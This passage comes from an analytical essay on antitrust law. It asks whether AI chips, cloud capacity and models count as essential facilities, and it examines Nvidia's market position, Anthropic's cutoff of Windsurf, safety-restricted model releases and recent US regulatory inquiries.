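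The majority's second reason is that enforced sharing makes judges "act as central planners", since they have to set such a price. Lipsky and Sidak, in *Essential Facilities* (1999), compare an essential facility to a natural monopoly, so a judge who orders access takes on a regulator's work. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1990 that a court cannot copy other suppliers' prices if there are no other suppliers, and cannot work out what price competition would have produced without studying costs and demand as a rate-setting agency does. One witness told the U.S. Department of Justice that General Motors and the FTC had argued for 19 years over what terms were "reasonable" in a dispute about car parts.

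A court ordering a chip maker to supply rivals would have to decide who gets the next delivery as well as the price. An order against a cloud provider would need terms for location, networking and guaranteed availability. An order against a model developer would have to cover speed, usage limits, safety restrictions and access to new versions, and the product might change before the litigation ended. Nachbar recalls that when American regulators made AT&T open its network to other services, they needed years of proceedings just to define the connections. He thinks access orders work only when the need for access and the definition of that access are both fairly stable.

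Several of the department's witnesses answered that a court can often use the terms the monopolist already gives its other customers. This approach suits AI better than it suited Verizon's network, because Nvidia, the cloud companies and the model developers all sell to outsiders. It does not help much in a shortage, when every chip a judge awards to one buyer is taken from another buyer's order. Pitofsky said that the difficulty of devising a remedy does not justify declaring all refusals lawful.

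The objection also applies mainly to courts. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar who thinks judges should stop forcing firms to deal with rivals, accepts that a legislature may sometimes choose to regulate a monopolist's prices. An access statute with a specialized regulator, or a regime such as Neutral Inference, would avoid much of this problem but could still discourage investment.

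The third reason is that negotiations between competitors may help them collude, and the majority called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust". Nvidia and a customer that designs competing chips might have to exchange production plans. Cloud companies might reveal their spare capacity and prices to each other, and model developers might reveal their release schedules. This reason is the weakest of the three when applied to AI, because the companies already trade with one another by choice. OpenAI signed a contract for Google's cloud services in 2025 while competing with Google's models, and SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic. A court order would add little to what such partners can already learn, and standard published terms would leave them less to negotiate.

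### A strict standard for Europe

European law has moved toward wider access since *Microsoft*. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024), wants the law on AI models to return to the strict conditions of *Magill*, *Bronner* and *IMS Health*.

Zapata Sevilla starts from the legal scholar Nicolas Petit's theory that large technology companies have monopolies in their core markets but compete hard with one another for new ones. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI and added ChatGPT to its Bing search engine to challenge Google's main business. Google put AI into its office software, where Microsoft is strongest. Petit argues that authorities should limit monopoly profits in markets that have already "tipped" to one firm and generally leave contested markets alone. Zapata Sevilla treats AI models as a contested market.

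He also thinks a developer has more reason to improve its model if it can use the model to win customers for its own applications. Forced access would increase competition in applications now but make future models somewhat worse. He therefore wants governments to encourage voluntary licensing first, for example by standardizing contract terms, and to compel access only where abuse is proven.

He is wary of a statutory duty to share because of what happened in telecommunications. More than twenty years after European countries began opening their telephone markets, he writes, the rules meant to promote competition seemed to be expanding rather than ending. Under *Slovak Telekom*, an access statute would also make ordinary competition cases easier to win, because nobody would have to prove indispensability. The comparison with telephones is imperfect, since regulation may have lasted there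 only because local networks remained hard to duplicate.

Zapata Sevilla also reports opposing views. Inge Graef, another competition scholar, argues that where switching costs and network effects protect the leader, authorities should promote competition within the market because there is little competition for the market left to preserve. Others add that incumbents' monopoly profits have already covered the cost of their research, and that innovation by the firms that gain access could outweigh any the incumbent gives up. The European Commission reasoned this way in *Microsoft*. Zapata Sevilla replies that any such calculation must include failed products such as Windows Phone and Google Plus.

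Neither side quantifies the trade-off. The claim about recovered investment fits Google and Microsoft much better than independent developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older monopoly to pay for their models. Zapata Sevilla's case also has a gap. He expects the market for the most capable models to concentrate because few companies can afford to build them, and Petit's theory supports intervention if that market tips to one firm.

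He concedes that indispensability may be too strict a condition for digital markets, where no law or physical obstacle stops someone from creating an alternative. In that case, he would relax the condition and examine the reasons for the refusal instead. Borrowing from *Aspen*, he would look for objective signs such as a short-term sacrifice of profit, and would find an abuse only if the conduct had no valid explanation except excluding competition.

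Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf would be a hard case under this test. Anthropic gave up revenue and said it did so because a competitor was about to own Windsurf. Areeda would have doubted that such evidence proves much, since he expected every refusal to have a competitive motive. Six months after the article appeared, the Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement in *Android Auto* for platforms built with outside users in mind, without requiring proof that exclusion was the owner's only purpose.

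### Partnerships instead of court orders

AI developers have less need for court-ordered access if they can get what they need by contract. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that they usually can. He is criticizing regulators who have investigated partnerships between technology companies and AI developers, but his explanation of why these partnerships form is also relevant to access duties.

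Barnett sees an efficient division of labor in which large companies supply money and data centers, while developers supply research skill. OpenAI needed more capital than venture investors would probably have risked, and he suggests it might still be a little-known start-up without Microsoft's commitment of about $13 billion. Regulators who obstruct such deals could leave model development to the few companies able to pay for it themselves.

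He also stresses that the partners remain free to deal with others. At first, OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, and in October it gave that up too. By then OpenAI had contracts with Oracle and Google, and one with CoreWeave worth $11.9 billion. It had also licensed its chatbot to Apple and was reportedly selling ChatGPT to businesses for less than Microsoft charged for competing products. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to make Amazon its "primary" cloud provider but not its only one.

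Barnett's broader evidence is less solid. He counts 648 AI firms in which 13 large technology companies invested between July 2019 and December 2025. That number is the sum of the companies' separate totals, so it includes AI21, a developer that five of them backed, five times. For Microsoft, he gives 25 firms in a table but about 96 in the text. The investments are clearly numerous, but the total is unreliable.

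His argument draws on an older one from the Chicago school of antitrust, which holds that a monopolist can earn its monopoly profit only once. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a legal research tool, and independent companies can build one for $40 plus the price of an AI model. A developer with the only suitable model can charge $60 for it and take the whole profit. Driving out the independent companies would earn the developer nothing more, unless it could build the tool for less than $40.

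Guggenberger considers this an exception that has turned into a rule. Barnett himself accepts that it fails when a monopolist excludes an equally efficient company to protect its original monopoly, as Microsoft allegedly did when Netscape's browser threatened Windows. A model developer could have the same motive if a successful application company might later train its own model.

Regulatory scrutiny may have helped bring about Microsoft's concessions, which Barnett takes as a sign that regulators have little to fix. The FTC demanded information about the partnerships in January 2024, British and European regulators were examining them too, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board that July. A partnership with one developer also doesn't help other developers that no large company wants to back.

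### How claims over data and chips fared

Earlier technology companies sued when they could not get access by contract. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2017, LinkedIn told it to stop. hiQ won a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2019 and again in 2022. The appeals court relied on the law against interfering with contracts and on a narrow reading of the federal anti-hacking statute, not on the essential facilities doctrine. The trial judge dismissed hiQ's antitrust claims in 2020 and later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The companies settled in December 2022.

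The FTC also failed when it challenged Facebook's refusal to let competing apps connect to its service. In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg held that a general policy of refusing competitors access was lawful. Cutting off apps that Facebook had previously served might have violated Section 2, but the cutoffs had happened too long ago for the FTC to obtain an injunction.

Plaintiffs have also invoked the doctrine to get access to chips. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, includes "high performance Intel microprocessors" in a long list of supposed essential facilities, along with elastic exercise bands and payphone service in Puerto Rico. In *Intergraph v. Intel* (1999), a federal appeals court lifted an order requiring Intel to keep supplying Intergraph, a computer maker, with chips and technical information, partly because Intergraph did not compete with Intel in microprocessors. An AI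 developer suing Nvidia would face the same objection unless it also designed chips.

Nachbar notes that successful claims are uncommon even in the lower courts that created the doctrine. The plaintiff must prove every element, beginning with monopoly power in a properly defined market, and a judge can dismiss the case before the plaintiff sees the defendant's internal documents. hiQ also asked for less than an AI plaintiff would. It could collect the profiles itself once LinkedIn stopped blocking it, whereas a company that wants chips, computing time or a model's answers needs a court to make the owner keep supplying them.

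## Do AI chips, cloud services and models meet the tests?

Supporters and critics of compulsory access disagree mainly about whether rivals can do without the input, whether its owner would profit from withholding it, whether supplying everyone is feasible, and whether anyone has turned a rival away without a good reason. Market evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all four questions, and the answers differ for chips, cloud capacity and models.

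### Substitutes for Nvidia, the big clouds and the leading models

Nvidia comes closest to being a monopolist. By the end of 2025 it accounted for about half of the AI chips sold and more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google had shipped the second-largest number, but mostly for its own data centers, so Nvidia's share of the chips available to other buyers was probably higher.

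But the alternatives are growing. AMD has deals worth billions of dollars with several AI laboratories and cloud companies, according to Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google rents out its own chips, TPUs, which it develops with Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, as Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Because the newer TPUs are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

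Google's TPUs would weaken a claim under *Bronner*, because they show that another very large company can develop its own supply. A start-up would have a slightly stronger claim under *MCI* because it cannot practically design its own chips, but it can still buy from AMD or rent TPUs if it reworks the software its engineers wrote for Nvidia's chips. A plaintiff's best reply is that these alternatives are scarce too. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all AI chips, including AMD's and Google's, so neither company can quickly produce more when Nvidia refuses a customer. Neither test settles whether a substitute counts if nobody can get enough of it.

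No single company holds a position in computing capacity like Nvidia's in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google owned the most. These are shares of ownership, not of the rental market, and the owners use much of the capacity themselves. A developer refused by one of these companies can try the others or a smaller specialist such as CoreWeave. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and it has several suppliers.

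Five large owners are a concentrated group, but the essential facilities doctrine deals with a single monopolist. The Supreme Court held the group in *Terminal Railroad* liable because its members had acted together. If each of the five owners turned away a customer for its own reasons, neither rule would help that customer. The European Commission's concern about the cost of leaving AWS or Azure mostly involves businesses that already keep their data and software there, not a developer looking for its next data center.

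Models are the easiest of the three to replace. In April 2026 Anthropic had 32% of enterprise API use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, according to Besanson's formal companion paper to the Besanson and Celani essay. Companies can also download and run open-weight models, although these tend to lag behind the best closed ones.

Besanson notes that software that routes requests among several models has made switching easier, but a product built around one model's special features is still hard to move. An application company that falls back on a weaker model could also lose customers. That would probably not meet the test in California, because *AliveCor* entitles a rival only to what it needs to compete, but it might be enough under *Android Auto*.

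### When exclusion pays

Suppose a rival coding tool has 1,000 customers and runs on a developer's model. The developer earns a margin of $4 a month per customer from supplying the model, and would earn $10 a month on each customer of its own tool. If the developer withholds the model and the rival closes, it loses $4,000 a month. The developer profits from this only if more than 40% of the rival's customers switch to its own tool, since 400 customers at $10 each replace the lost $4,000. The table uses these invented margins to show how the result changes.

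| After the developer withholds the model | Lost on sales to the rival | Earned from customers who move to its tool | Earned by selling the remaining capacity to others | Net monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival closes and 50% of its customers move | $4,000 | $5,000 | $0 | +$1,000 |
| The rival closes and 30% move | $4,000 | $3,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| The rival adopts another model and loses 10% of its customers, all to the developer | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 | −$3,000 |
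| The rival closes during a shortage, 30% move, and other buyers take the capacity that the remaining 70% used | $4,000 | $3,000 | $2,800 | +$1,800 |

A refusal is therefore least profitable where the rival can easily switch, which is the position of most companies that build on models today.

Besanson's paper applies the same trade-off to the quality of service instead of outright refusal. One provider sells model access to a number of identical rivals and also has its own application. It sets the access price and chooses how good a service to give the rivals and itself. Customers then choose among the applications according to quality and price. The provider gives its rivals worse service when

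α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the provider's gain from winning customers. It depends on how much the model contributes to an application's quality (α), the provider's margin on its own application (m), and the market shares of that application (S) and of each rival (s). The right side is the access revenue the provider loses when rivals leave. It depends on the access price (p), the probability that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to service quality (η), and the quality that rivals receive (q). The quality gap widens as the application margin rises, and narrows as access brings in more revenue or rivals become more likely to leave.

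Besanson then estimates the gap for actual companies on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic's figure is low because about 80% of its revenue comes from enterprise customers and API sales, which it would put at risk. Besanson gives no number for coding tools, where Claude Code competes with Anthropic's own customers, and recommends monitoring. He warns that the calibration is stylized, that the figures are "not structural estimates", and that nobody had systematically measured such gaps in public data. The model also assumes a single provider, although three large ones compete.

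More seriously, the figures do not follow from the paper's own equations. With the paper's values for Google (α of 0.8, m of 0.4 and a cost parameter of 1), the quality that Google gives its own application equals 0.32 × S × (1 − S). That can never exceed 0.08, so the gap cannot be 0.27. The equation for the gap also omits the breadth of each company's product range, which according to the paper largely determines the ranking. The model explains when discrimination would be profitable, but the ranking of companies is little more than informed judgment.

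### What a shortage does to a claim

Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In 2025, the supply of chips was limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. A court order requiring Nvidia to supply one more customer would not increase the supply of memory or packaging.

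As the last row of the table shows, a supplier loses little by refusing to sell to a rival during a shortage. If other buyers will take everything the rival would have bought, at the same margin, refusing is profitable even when only a few of the rival's customers switch. That is a reason to worry about Nvidia, which has stakes in some AI developers and not in others.

But the same shortage weakens a claim under *Aspen*, which depends on showing that the defendant sacrificed profit. A chip maker that sells a rival's allotment to the next customer in line gives up no profit, so its motive is much harder to infer. It can also argue that it lacks capacity, which is relevant to whether sharing is feasible under *MCI* and can be an objective justification under *Bronner*.

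A shortage does not justify every refusal to supply. A supplier that cuts every order by a fifth is rationing, but if it fills its favorites' orders and sends a rival nothing, the shortage alone does not explain the refusal. Its delivery records could show this favoritism. The doctrine fits less well further up the supply chain, where TSMC packages the chips. TSMC manufactures other companies' designs and sells no AI chips of its own, so it has no rival chip designer to exclude.

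### Windsurf loses direct access to Claude

The best-documented refusal in the AI industry involved Anthropic's models and the coding company Windsurf. In the spring of 2025, news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic then cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the reported takeover was the main reason and limited computing resources were another.

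Windsurf could still buy some capacity for the older Claude models from other companies, though not enough, and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Anthropic restored direct access in July, after the OpenAI deal had collapsed and another coding company, Cognition, had agreed to buy Windsurf. A Windsurf executive said that usage had not dropped significantly in the meantime, but that getting Claude back was "users' #1 request and frustration", according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025).

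No court has ruled on the episode, so applying the legal tests to it means inferring from earlier judgments. An *MCI* claim would probably fail at the first element because Anthropic was far from a monopoly. It had about a third of enterprise API use in 2026, and OpenAI and Google offered models of similar quality. Windsurf might argue for a narrower market for coding models, but Claude Code's 54% share of AI programming tools would not prove power in that market, because it measures sales of Anthropic's application, not of its models. Windsurf's steady usage also suggests that it could compete without direct access, although the evidence comes from the company itself and covers only a few weeks.

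However, Windsurf looks much more like Highlands than like Verizon's rivals on the facts that separated *Aspen* from *Trinko*. Anthropic had supplied Windsurf voluntarily, not because a statute required it to. Anthropic sells access to Claude through a public API at published prices, so a court would not have to invent a product or calculate a price. Windsurf was apparently ready to pay for that access.

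Anthropic's explanation would then matter. Capacity alone does not explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf, since The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf's competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch. The wish not to supply OpenAI explains it better. Anthropic went on supplying other coding tools and took Windsurf back once OpenAI was no longer involved, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to eliminate Claude Code's competitors. In any case, a refusal that resembles *Aspen* is still lawful under Section 2 unless the seller has monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it.

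Windsurf would have a better argument under European law. Because a developer creates a public API for other companies to build on, Windsurf would probably not have to prove indispensability under *Android Auto*. It would have to under *Bronner*, and would lose because it had substitutes. Under *Android Auto*, Windsurf would need to show that Claude made its product more attractive, which its users' complaints support, and that the refusal could harm competition. The justifications that the Court of Justice accepted in *Android Auto* do not include a desire not to supply a competitor.

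Windsurf would still have to prove that Anthropic was dominant, which is difficult with a share of about a third. A court might also see an important difference from Google's refusal, which concerned making an app compatible with its system, whereas each additional customer for a model uses up computing capacity.

### Restricting a model for safety

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners in a program called Project Glasswing. Besanson estimates that there were about twelve partners and that 95% of Anthropic's paying customers had no access. A cybersecurity company outside the program would have had a stronger argument than Windsurf that it had no adequate substitute, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's generally available model on security tests. But it would have had no *Aspen* claim, because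 Anthropic had never supplied it with the model.

Safety could be a legitimate reason for such a refusal under either legal system. Under *Android Auto*, a company can refuse access that would threaten the security or integrity of the platform itself. Using a model to harm outsiders is a different danger, so Anthropic would probably have to rely on the broader idea of objective justification. It is hard to tell whether a restriction is really meant for safety or uses safety as an excuse.

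Besanson proposes three conditions. The developer must publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and explain what would have to happen before a wider release. Besanson finds that Anthropic met all three, and notes that the partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. Including them is good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to weaken rivals. But it does not satisfy the second condition, because many smaller companies also defend computer systems, and twelve partners can hardly include everyone with a comparable need.

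A government can also decide that access should be refused. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals on national security grounds (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026). An excluded customer could not easily argue that Anthropic did this to suppress competition.

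### Willing suppliers and official inquiries

Some companies supply their rivals without any legal duty. SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with compute, perhaps because refusing would mostly have helped other competitors. If Anthropic lost customers for lack of compute, many would go to OpenAI or Google, which together had 45% of enterprise API use, while xAI and all the smaller providers shared at most 23%. SpaceX would also lose its income from Anthropic.

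If SpaceX had monopoly power over compute, which it does not appear to have, it would face more legal risk under *Aspen* for ending a profitable voluntary arrangement with a rival than for never starting one. A cautious monopolist might therefore avoid dealing with rivals.

American enforcers have so far looked mainly at deals and partnerships. In January 2025, the FTC issued a staff report on partnerships and investments between the largest cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). These deals bear on access indirectly, since a cloud company with a stake in one developer has a reason to serve that developer first, but FTC staff did not accuse any company of refusing supply. In the related field of chip design, Qualcomm used contract law against Arm, which licenses designs to chip makers. A federal jury found in October 2026 that Arm had breached a license and interfered with Qualcomm's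 relationship with Meta, and awarded $2 in damages, according to Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*.

The Justice Department is examining Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download open models, for $12.9 billion. Officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. This is a merger question, but it also involves access because Nvidia could later favor its own chips on the platform. The company has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud providers. According to The News International's *DOJ probes Nvidia’s $17B Groq AI licensing deal over antitrust evasion concerns* (2026), the department is also asking whether Nvidia structured a licensing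 deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid antitrust review, but that question does not concern access.

One line of inquiry does concern access directly. Bao, citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, writes that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, customers who declined the other products would have received fewer of the chips they needed. American lawyers would call that tying, or using power over one product to sell another, and a plaintiff could challenge it without relying on the essential facilities doctrine. The investigation began under the Biden administration and has not produced a public accusation.
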